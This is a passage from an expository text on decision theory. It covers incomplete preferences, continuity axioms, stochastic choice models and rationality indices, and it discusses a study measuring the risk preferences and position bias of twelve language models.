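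So we can't tell from the preferences alone whether they belong to two people with settled tastes or to one person who hesitates over the whole range. *Constructive Decision Theory* describes the second case as a lack of confidence in one's own tastes, perhaps because the person hasn't had time to think. The preferences do determine the ends of the range, however. Without lotteries, many pairs of hourly rates reproduced the same gaps between four flights, but here changing 0.3 to 0.31 would change how the flight compares with some ticket.

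Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok left open whether the theorem holds for every set of outcomes when each lottery has finitely many prizes. Leonetti proves that it does if the set is countable. For every uncountable set, some preference satisfies the axioms but has no representing set of utilities. The preference's cone contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, but it isn't closed in the stronger sense that the boundary argument requires.

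McCarthy and colleagues recover the theorem in some of these cases by adding an axiom, *countable domination*. The axiom requires a countable list of improvements such that every improvement is at most finitely many times as large as some improvement on the list. This is much weaker than the Archimedean condition.

### How two continuity conditions imply completeness

The couple strictly prefers the flight to a 30% ticket, but even a tiny chance of cancellation can remove this preference. Suppose the flight is cancelled with probability ε, in which case they arrive next week. The flight is then worth 0.3(1 − ε) to Ann, so she prefers the ticket, while Ben still prefers the flight. The couple therefore no longer has a preference, however small ε is.

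This violates the Archimedean condition. The couple prefers the flight to the ticket and the ticket to next week, but no mixture of the flight with next week is better than the ticket. Unlike the traveller who rejects every chance of a crash, neither Ann nor Ben treats anything as infinitely bad, and each satisfies the condition individually. The violation arises because Ann is exactly indifferent between the flight and the ticket, so any chance of next week, however small, makes her prefer the ticket.

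Ann and Ben could instead prefer an option only when both of them strictly prefer it. A small enough chance of cancellation would then never undo a preference. But they would not rank the flight against a 30% ticket, although they would prefer the flight to every ticket with a lower chance. This violates *mixture continuity*, which requires a weak preference to hold for a mixture if it holds for mixtures arbitrarily close to it.

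As the ticket improves, their preference for the flight has to end somewhere. Mixture continuity requires the preference to hold at the boundary, and the Archimedean condition requires a strict preference to extend slightly beyond it. Someone with complete preferences can satisfy both conditions because the boundary is a tie, which is a weak preference but not a strict one, so the Archimedean condition doesn't require it to extend further.

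The economist David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that the conflict is general, even for options that aren't lotteries. He showed that a preorder with at least one strict preference, on a connected space, must be complete if two conditions hold for every option. The options at least as good as it form a closed set, and so do those at most as good. The strictly better options form an open set, and so do the strictly worse ones.

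A short proof twice uses the fact that, in a connected space, the only non-empty set that is both open and closed is the whole space.

1. Take any x ≻ y. The options that are better than y or worse than x form an open set. The options that are at least as good as y or at most as good as x form a closed set. These are the same set, because anything that ties with y is worse than x, and anything that ties with x is better than y. So every option is better than y or worse than x.
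2. Suppose v and w are unranked. By step 1, v is better than y or worse than x. Assume v ≻ y, since the other case is a mirror image. Step 1 applied to v and y means that w is better than y or worse than v. It isn't worse than v, so w ≻ y.
3. The options worse than both v and w form an open set that contains y. The options at most as good as both form a closed set. These are again the same set, because an option that tied with v or w would link the two and so rank them. The set must therefore be the whole space, but it doesn't contain v. So no two options can be unranked.

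Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, applied this theorem to lotteries over finitely many outcomes. Mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition concern only mixtures along a line, but he showed that with independence they give the closed and open sets that Schmeidler's theorem requires, so together they imply completeness. Aumann had observed that the two conditions are equivalent when preferences are complete. So for any preorder that satisfies independence and has at least one strict preference, any two of completeness, mixture continuity and the Archimedean condition imply the third.

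In *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) reach the same conclusion without assuming independence and with only a weaker form of transitivity. They call incomplete preferences *fragile* if an arbitrarily small change can remove a strict preference, as under the couple's first rule, and *flimsy* if such a change can turn an unranked pair into a ranked one, as under the second.

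Galaabaatar and colleagues also think that neither continuity condition can be refuted empirically. But together the two conditions imply completeness, which a few answers to the small-improvement test can call into question. An economist who adopts both for technical convenience therefore makes a substantial assumption about people.

### Weaker Archimedean conditions

The stricter rule satisfies the Archimedean condition for two people, but may violate it when the set of utilities is infinite. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives an example, restated here with flights. Suppose a traveller knows only that she prefers tonight to tomorrow and tomorrow to next week. Her set then contains every value for tomorrow strictly between 0 and 1. Even a 99.9% ticket is unranked against tomorrow's flight, because some of these values are above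 0.999 and others are below it.

This traveller prefers arriving tonight to arriving tomorrow, but if trying to arrive tonight carries any chance of being stuck until next week, she has no preference between the two. She differs from the traveller who fears a crash, who would prefer the safe option.

Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore replace the Archimedean condition with one about limits. Suppose each lottery in one sequence is worse than its counterpart in another, and the first sequence converges to H and the second to M. Their axiom requires H to be worse than anything better than M, and M to be better than anything worse than H, but it doesn't require H to be worse than M. For complete preferences that satisfy independence, the axiom implies the usual Archimedean condition.

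Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, stay closer to the original. They assume a worst outcome and call an improvement trivial if it only moves probability from that outcome to others. Suppose someone's only opinion is that arriving next week is the worst outcome, and she has a 30% chance of arriving tonight and a 30% chance of arriving tomorrow. Raising the chance of tomorrow to 40% by lowering the chance of next week would be a trivial improvement.

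But if the improved offer also carries a tiny risk of cancellation, her chance of arriving tonight falls just below 30%. She would then have no basis for comparing the offers, because she would have to weigh arriving tonight against arriving tomorrow. The usual Archimedean condition thus rules out a person with almost no opinions, who ought to be the simplest case. Zaffalon and Miranda apply the condition only to non-trivial preferences and still obtain a representation by sets of expected utilities.

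When preferences are incomplete, the exact wording of an axiom matters. Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, compared six systems of axioms that are equivalent for complete preferences. When he replaced completeness with the weaker requirement that every lottery be as good as itself, only two of the six remained equivalent.

Textbook continuity, for example, requires a break-even probability. Ann and Ben's first rule satisfies the limit axiom of the multi-utility theorem but not textbook continuity, because no ticket is exactly as good to them as the flight. Conversely, in one of Sauro's examples, moving probability from outcome a to outcome b is an improvement unless it makes b certain. All the required break-even probabilities exist, but the limit axiom fails because every lottery between a and b is better than a for certain, while b for certain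 is unranked against a.

### Gaps in beliefs as well as tastes

So far everyone has known the probabilities. If Ann and Ben must judge how likely a ferry is to sail, they may disagree about that too. Seidenfeld and colleagues study *horse lotteries*, options that yield different lotteries depending on the state of the world. They describe preferences over these with a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution over the states and a utility function.

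Suppose a ferry booking gets the couple there tomorrow if the ferry sails and next week if it doesn't. Suppose also that Ann and Ben disagree more than before about the value of arriving tomorrow.

| | Chance that the ferry sails | Value of tomorrow | Value of the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Someone with their average belief and taste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

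Both prefer a 20% ticket, which is worth 0.2 to each of them. But someone with their average belief and average taste would choose the ferry, even though both prefer the ticket. This can't happen when everyone agrees on the odds and only utilities are averaged.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that no other compromise works either. Suppose two people differ in both beliefs and utilities but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way. Then the only probability–utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two. A set of two isolated pairs isn't convex, so the boundary argument can't be used, and Seidenfeld and colleagues instead adapt Szpilrajn's method of extending a partial ordering.

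Ann and Ben could average their final valuations of each option, which would respect every preference they share. But the average would value tomorrow at 0.32 if the ferry sails and 0.68 if it doesn't, although neither of them thinks the ferry affects tomorrow's value. Nau shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that dropping completeness from the standard axioms for horse lotteries leads to a convex set of such *state-dependent* valuations. At least one valuation in the set must be an ordinary probability–utility pair, but representing the preferences with ordinary pairs alone requires a stronger axiom.

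### What choosing one utility assumes

Suppose a program that books for Ann and Ben needs a single utility, and tomorrow is again worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. Their average is 0.45, which puts tomorrow's flight above a 42% ticket. This average isn't neutral, because the zero and unit of each person's utility are arbitrary. It treats the difference between next week and tonight as equally large for both people. We could equally well rescale the utilities before averaging so that a smaller difference, such as the one between tomorrow and tonight, is equal for both.

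| Difference treated as equal for Ann and Ben | Resulting value of tomorrow |
|---|---|
| Next week to tonight | 0.45 |
| Next week to tomorrow | 0.40 |
| Tomorrow to tonight | 0.49 |

All three methods give Ann and Ben equal weight, but the second ranks the 42% ticket above the flight. Choosing a method means deciding how to compare Ann's gains with Ben's, a comparison that neither person's preferences contain.

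If the set describes one hesitant person, a value of 0.45 is a prediction of where further thought would lead her. Her present preferences support 0.45 no more than they support 0.35.

There is a practical argument for settling on one utility function anyway. Suppose Ann and Ben hold a flight for tomorrow with a 5% chance of a transfer that gets them there tonight. They swap it for a 45% ticket, though they don't rank either above the other, and then swap that ticket for the plain flight, which they don't rank against the ticket either. They both like the plain flight less than the one they started with.

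Maximising any one value between 0.3 and 0.6 would prevent this, but they could also refuse any option they rank below one they have already given up. That rule would block the second swap without committing them to a view about 42% tickets.

Sauro suggests that a program acting for a user can instead discard any option that is worse than another available one, and ask the user to choose among the rest. For Ann and Ben, this works as long as the ticket is still on sale when they answer.

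## From noisy choices to utilities

Ann and Ben always give the same answer when they face the same two options, but real people often don't. If we offer a traveller the same two flights ten times, she may choose the first seven times and the second three times. This inconsistency makes her ranking harder to determine, but it can also show how strong her preferences are, which a ranking doesn't. If she chooses flight A over flight B 95% of the time, and B over flight C only 55% of the time, she probably prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers B to C.

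Psychologists have measured sensations this way since Gustav Fechner in 1860. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, quote an old rule that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people always or never notice them. The exception applies to preferences too, since people always choose six cents over five and thousands of dollars over nothing, but the two gains aren't equally large. Choice rates can measure how strong a preference is only if the respondent sometimes chooses the worse option.

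### Debreu's theorem on choice rates

Let P(a, b) be the probability that someone chooses a when she has to pick either a or b. We want a utility function u such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Gerard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that such a function exists under two conditions:

- **The quadruple condition.** If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).
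- **Solvability.** If P(b, a) ≥ q ≥ P(c, a), there is an option d with P(d, a) = q.

If such a utility function exists, the quadruple condition must hold, because we can rearrange u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Four accurate choice rates that violate the condition are therefore enough to show that no such function exists.

Solvability again lets us construct a standard sequence. We look for an option that the traveller chooses over A 60% of the time, then one that she chooses over that option 60% of the time, and so on. Each step counts as an equal difference in utility, so the resulting scale is cardinal.

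Debreu needs no separate Archimedean condition, because his solvability condition covers every rate q in the range. Suppose an endless standard sequence stayed below some option. The rates at which she chose its members over the first one would rise towards a limit, and by solvability she would choose some option d over the first one at exactly that limiting rate. An option one step below d would be worse than some member of the sequence, so the next member would be better than d, which is impossible because d is at the limit. Davidson and Marschak also give a version that requires less exact matches, such as an option midway between any two others, but it needs a separate Archimedean condition.

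The experimenters planned to estimate choice rates by repeatedly offering students the same pairs of small bets. In a pilot study, the students nearly always repeated their earlier choices, apparently from memory, so almost every rate would have been 0 or 1. In the main experiment, none of the 17 students saw the same pair twice. Memory is less of a problem with language models, since a researcher can ask each question in a new session.

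### What a noise model adds

Debreu's theorem implies that P(a, b) = F(u(a) − u(b)) for some increasing function F. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) calls this a *strong utility representation*. The theorem doesn't assume a formula for F, but it requires a rich set of options to measure differences. Researchers with a short list of options usually assume a formula for F instead.

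In the model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, each option's utility varies from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses whichever is higher at the time. If the utilities are independent draws from normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, then

P(a, b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to language models' choices. The *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, uses a slightly different curve:

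P(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

Under this formula, the odds of choosing a over b are e^(u(a) − u(b)), so odds multiply along a chain of options. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in each case. The odds of A over C should then be about 7.3 to 1, so A should beat C 88% of the time. A Thurstone model with equal standard deviations predicts 89%.

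The choice of curve matters more over longer chains. If six options are ordered so that each beats the next 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that the last will beat the first about seven times in 1,000, while the equal-variance Thurstone model predicts about once in 1,000.

Both models assume that the noise has the same shape for every pair, except in the version of Thurstone's model with unequal variances. *Time will tell* (2018) explains that this assumption lets researchers use how often two options each beat a third to infer which of the two is preferred, even if nobody has compared them directly. The choice data don't guarantee that the inference is right. The paper shows how response times can provide further evidence.

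Suppose that A beats C only 60% of the time. If each rate comes from hundreds of repetitions, this rules out the Bradley–Terry model. No other increasing F would fit either, because A's utility exceeds C's by more than it exceeds B's, so A should beat C more than 73% of the time. With only ten repetitions the evidence would be weaker, because an option with a true rate of 88% would win six times or fewer about 2% of the time, and the two 73% figures would also be rough estimates.

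A fitting program will still return utilities for these data. With equal numbers of observations for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry utilities predict rates of 61%, 61% and 72%, each about 12 percentage points from the observed rate. But the model correctly predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, so a researcher who checked only that would find 100% accuracy.

### Transitivity for choice rates

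H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proposed counting A as at least as good as B if a person chooses A over B at least half the time. *CurmElo*, a paper on forced-choice rankings, adopts this rule. These majority preferences are transitive if, whenever the person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least half the time.
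- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two rates.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the two rates.

Another possibility is that the person has a complete ranking on every occasion, but not always the same one. For such a mixture of rankings, any three options must satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

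P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

The inequality holds because A ranks above B and B above C at the same time on at least a share P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1 of occasions, and A ranks above C on all of those. Conversely, with up to five options, if every three satisfy the inequality, some mixture of rankings produces the rates. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe and found that their preferences varied but were transitive.

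The table applies each condition to the same figures, with A beating B and B beating C 73% of the time.

| Condition | Required rate for A over C | Does 60% satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 88% | No |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 73% | No |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 73% | No |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Yes |
| Triangle inequality | At least 46% | Yes |

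So the 60% rate is compatible with one underlying ranking, A ≻ B ≻ C, if some comparisons are noisier than others. It is also compatible with a ranking that changes between occasions. For example, the person might hold A ≻ B ≻ C on 60% of occasions, C ≻ B ≻ A on 14%, and B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B on 13% each.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model don't imply each other. Choosing A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 55% satisfies the weak condition but violates the triangle inequality, which the mixture model requires. Conversely, someone who has the rankings A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B equally often is transitive on every occasion, but she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. A cycle in the majority answers therefore rules out random error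 around a single ranking, but it doesn't show that she ever had cyclic preferences.

The weak condition can also fail by a small margin. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each only slightly more than half the time. Someone indifferent between all three would choose in almost the same way.

### When some comparisons are harder than others

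Strong stochastic transitivity can fail even when a person has one ranking and a utility for every option. Suppose that in a Thurstone model, options A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 0 and 5. C could be a flight with an unfamiliar airline, which the person imagines very differently each time.

| Pair | Difference in means | Standard deviation of the difference | Rate for the better option |
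|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| B and C | 1 | 5 | 58% |
| A and C | 2 | 5.1 | 65% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time, but the rate is only 65%. The weak condition holds, as it always does in this model, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time. The means are equally spaced, but applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the two neighbouring pairs would make the gap between A and B five times the gap between B and C, because the formula treats noise about C as closeness in value.

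Noise may also depend on the pair of options being compared instead of on the individual option. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) analyses models in which the choice rate depends on the utility gap and the difficulty of the choice. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), choices tend to be more random when the comparison requires trade-offs between very different attributes.

In the earlier flight example, a traveller might choose A+ over A 99% of the time, because the flights differ only by €10. She might choose A over B 50% of the time and A+ over B 52% of the time, because she has to weigh money against hours. Strong stochastic transitivity would require her to choose A+ over B at least 99% of the time.

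*Is Complexity the Problem?* matches the three conditions to three types of model. Strong stochastic transitivity allows no separate role for the difficulty of comparing two options. The moderate version allows one, but the difficulty of comparing x with z can't exceed the combined difficulty of comparing x with y and y with z. The weak version removes that limit.

Weaker assumptions make estimation harder. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies how accurately we can estimate the full table of choice rates among n options. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the best achievable error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. The paper proves that under the moderate and weak conditions the error doesn't shrink towards zero, so these conditions "do not permit meaningful estimation". A researcher who wants precise rates from few repetitions therefore has to assume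 something stronger than a single ranking.

### Differences too small to notice

R. Duncan Luce introduced *semiorders* in 1956 to describe the preferences of people who can't notice small differences. In a semiorder, a person prefers x to y exactly when the utility u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold. For example, a coffee drinker can't taste one extra grain of sugar but can taste a thousand.

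Suppose she chooses at random when the difference is below the threshold and always picks the better cup otherwise. Take three cups, ordered from best to worst. She can tell the first from the third, but neither from the second. Half the time she picks the third cup over the second, and half the time she picks the second over the first. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires her to pick the third over the first at least half the time, but she never does. So a person can have a utility function and still fail the weakest of the three conditions.

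Thurstone's model has no threshold, and even one grain shifts the rate slightly, perhaps to 50.4%. An experimenter would need about 60,000 repetitions to distinguish that reliably from 50%, so we can rarely tell from data near the threshold which model is right.

But a fixed threshold can't explain the first travel assistant's preferences. It prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, so the utility gap in each pair must exceed the threshold. Together, these gaps imply that u(A+) + u(B+) exceeds u(A) + u(B) by more than twice the threshold. So either u(A+) exceeds u(B) or u(B+) exceeds u(A) by more than the threshold. The assistant would then have to prefer A+ to B or B+ to A, but it has neither preference.

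### What a 50% rate can mean

At least four situations can lead someone to choose A over B half the time, so that rate alone doesn't show that she likes them equally. Davidson and Marschak define "stochastic indifference" as choosing at that rate.

| Possible cause | If we swap the order of A and B | If we improve A slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Still 50% | A+ beats B as often as it beats A |
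| Incomparability, with an arbitrary choice | Still 50% | Stays near 50% |
| A mixture of rankings | Still 50% | Can stay near 50% |
| Position bias | The same position keeps winning | Position may still decide |

With position bias, the 50% appears only after averaging over both orders. A respondent who always picks the first option chooses A whenever it comes first and never when it comes second. The second and fourth causes can occur together, because a respondent with no ranking may pick whichever option comes first.

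The preferences in a mixture can be strong. Suppose a traveller values an hour at €20 on quiet days and €50 on busy ones. She chooses A over B on quiet days and B over A on busy days, and a €10 discount on either flight doesn't change her choice on either kind of day. To distinguish her from an arbitrary chooser, we could ask her to choose between A and B, then between A+ and B+ on the same day. Her two answers would always favour the same route, while an arbitrary chooser's would do so only half the time. An experiment that asks every question in a new session cannot provide this evidence.

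### Softmax as a random utility model

Language models produce choice probabilities directly. For every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, a model computes a score called a *logit*. The *softmax* rule turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has logit u_i, its probability is

e^(u_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(u_j/τ),

where τ is a setting called the *temperature* and the sum covers all tokens. The software then draws a token at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this procedure is exactly a random utility model with the logits as utilities.

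We can see this by adding τε_i to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. The ε_i are independent random numbers with a *Gumbel distribution*, which means that each is below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)).

1. Token i wins if ε_j < ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ for every other token j.
2. Write t for e^(−ε_i). For a given t, token j satisfies this inequality with probability exp(−t·e^((u_j − u_i)/τ)). The draws are independent, so we multiply these probabilities together.
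3. Since ε_i has a Gumbel distribution, t has density e^(−t). Averaging the product over t gives the integral of e^(−Kt) from 0 to infinity, which is 1/K, where K is the sum of e^(u_j − u_i)/τ) over all tokens, including i itself.
4. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by e^(u_i/τ) gives the softmax formula.

When there are only two possible tokens, sampling follows the Bradley–Terry model. With a logit gap of 1, the token with the higher logit is chosen 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, this rate approaches 100% for any gap, so the choices reveal only a ranking.

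The identity holds for every prompt because it would hold for any source of random tokens, even a coin toss. If "A" comes up with probability p and "B" with probability 1 − p, we can set their logits to ln p and ln(1 − p), and softmax at a temperature of 1 returns exactly those probabilities.

The logits belong to the answer labels in one prompt, not to the options the labels stand for, and softmax doesn't connect the logits in different prompts. Suppose three prompts compare a library with a bridge, the bridge with a park, and the park with the library, and the first option in each pair has a logit advantage of 1. Each prompt on its own would fit a random utility model perfectly, but the three rates of 73% would form a cycle. They would violate even the triangle inequality, since 0.73 + 0.73 − 0.27 is greater than 1.

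Buchanan and Foster note that a ranking within one menu is "transitive by construction", and they treat consistency across prompts as something to test. To link the prompts, they assume that a label's logit equals κ times the utility of its option, plus a constant that depends on the prompt, with the same κ for every prompt.

### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly for the seven models with public weights, and mostly estimated the probabilities for the five proprietary models by repeating each question 20 to 50 times.

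They ran six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** is the probability that the model gives one of the allowed answers.
- **Reflexivity** measures whether two labels for the same portfolio get equal probability.
- **Monotonicity** requires a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to be the more likely choice.
- **Transitivity** checks whether choices among three portfolios, in separate prompts, form a ranking.
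- **Continuity** follows a gradual change from a worse portfolio to a better one and checks that the preference switches along the way.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives** requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other scores.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
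|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
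| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

The completeness and continuity tests measure less than their names suggest. A model with no ranking of two portfolios can still score 1 on completeness by always answering "A" or "B". A model whose preference jumped from 10% to 90% would pass the continuity test, which only checks that the rates fall on both sides of 50%.

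The transitivity scores are more informative, since softmax doesn't guarantee transitivity. But Buchanan and Foster calculated them after asking each question in both orders and averaging the logit gaps, which removes any constant bonus for either position. A user who asks only once gets an answer without this correction. Portfolios described by two numbers are also easier to rank consistently than options like a library and a park.

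The reflexivity scores show how large the effect of position can be. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the best score, 0.836, which corresponds to an average split of 58% to 42% between identical portfolios. Qwen 3 (14B) put more than 99.9% on one label. Buchanan and Foster argue that this effect has no economic consequence, because it matters only when the portfolios are identical, so either choice is equally good.

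The paper's appendix contradicts this. For the seven models with public weights, it reports how often the model chose the same position in both orders. This never happened in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were equal. Position therefore often decides close choices, which reveal the most about how a model weighs return against risk.

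Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds automatically within one softmax calculation, because the odds between two tokens depend only on their logits. But describing a third portfolio changes the prompt, which can change all the logits. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. That would turn a 73% preference into 98% or 15%, depending on the direction.

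Part of the variation in these scores comes from how decisive the models are. The index depends on the absolute change in the log odds, so a model with large logit gaps scores worse than one with small gaps for the same proportional change. One extra percentage point of expected return moved Gemma 4's logit gap by about 1.5 and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s by about 0.04, and these two models had the lowest and highest scores. Still, the failures are a serious problem for a cardinal scale. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences, which choice rates were supposed to measure, isn't.

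They also fitted a utility of μ − β(μ² + σ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. In this range, a model's β can change which portfolio it prefers. A portfolio with a 10% return and a 35% standard deviation has a higher utility than one with 5% and 20% if β is below about 0.0056. Qwen 3 (8B), at 0.0031, would therefore choose the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3, at 0.0114, would choose the safer one.

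These estimates can depend heavily on wording. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Ministral 3's β fell to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. With these lower values, both models would switch to the riskier portfolio in the example. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. So even in this narrow setting, not every model has a stable attitude to risk.

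When Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering, the estimated position bias grew in all four, and in Qwen 3 (8B) it also changed direction.

Training worked better. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new menus. Both errors are small but larger than the reported standard errors can explain. Reflexivity rose above 0.98 in both versions. The score for irrelevant alternatives rose to 0.948 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.800 in the more risk-averse one, even though the training penalised changes in the odds when a worse option was added to the menu.

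## Measuring how far a set of preferences is from any utility function

Economists and statisticians have several ways to measure how far a set of choices is from the nearest set that a utility function could produce. Separate scores for transitivity, continuity and so on don't measure this overall distance for a model's answers. Someone who gives one careless answer in a thousand violates transitivity, and so does someone who has no ranking at all. The distance measures count different things, so the same choices can be nearly perfect by one measure and poor by another.

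### Counting the choices that don't fit

One measure is the smallest number of choices we would have to reverse to remove every cycle. Suppose a diner compares every pair of ten restaurants. Her choices fit one ranking in 44 of the 45 pairs, but in the other she picks the worst restaurant over the best. Reversing that choice removes every cycle, so her distance from a ranking is 1.

She looks less consistent if we count the cycles themselves. A *circular triad* is a set of three options whose comparisons form a cycle. Her one odd choice creates eight of them, because each of the other eight restaurants forms a cycle with the best and the worst. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, restate Kendall and Smith's formula for the number of circular triads among n options:

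n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × the sum over all options of (wins − losses)².

For the diner, this is 41.25 − 33.25 = 8. The formula is easy to compute, but finding the fewest reversals is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set of options.

The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest share of the choices that a single utility function can explain. When every choice is between two options, the index gives the same information as the minimum number of reversals, because the choices we would discard to make the rest consistent are the ones we would otherwise reverse. The diner's index is 44/45, or about 98%.

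Both measures treat every mistake as equally bad, but if the diner sees all ten restaurants at once, picking the second best is a smaller mistake than picking the worst. The *swaps index*, which Apesteguia and Ballester propose in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, counts the available options that rank above the chosen one. The count is 1 for the second-best restaurant and 9 for the worst. The index uses whichever ranking makes the average count smallest.

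Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this is the person's true ranking if, for any two options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Random utility models with independent, identically distributed errors satisfy this condition. The condition can fail if she sometimes overlooks good options.

The swaps index is less suitable for comparing noisy choosers. Suppose Ann prefers A to B to C and picks the option she prefers 60% of the time in every pair. Ben chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, so his majority choices form a cycle. The nearest ranking for both is A, B, C. It conflicts with 40% of Ann's choices but only 27% of Ben's, so Ben looks more rational on this index. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* criticises the index for largely ignoring such cycles. *Decision Making under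 Dual-System Thinking* (2026) gives further examples, including some where the nearest ranking is a compromise that differs from the person's true preference.

### Afriat's theorem and choices within a budget

Economists often study how people divide a budget among several goods. Suppose a shopper spends €10 on each of two days.

| | Apple price | Pear price | Basket | Cost at day 1 prices | Cost at day 2 prices |
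|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | €0.50 | €1.00 | 4 apples, 8 pears | €10 | €8 |
| Day 2 | €1.00 | €0.50 | 10 apples | €5 | €10 |

On day 1 she could have bought the day 2 basket and had €5 left, so she seems to prefer the day 1 basket. On day 2 she could have bought the day 1 basket and had €2 left, so she seems to prefer the day 2 basket. If she always likes having more, no utility function fits both purchases.

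The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out cycles like this of any length. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that utility maximisation requires nothing else of a finite set of purchases. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives three equivalent conditions:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Each purchase t has a number u_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every other purchase s, u_s − u_t is at most λ_t times the extra cost of basket s over basket t at the prices of purchase t.
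- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function for which every basket was the best she could afford.

We can think of u_t as the utility of basket t and λ_t as the value of one more euro at that time. For the shopper, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −5λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive. When a solution exists, it is rarely unique, as with the fares and flight times.

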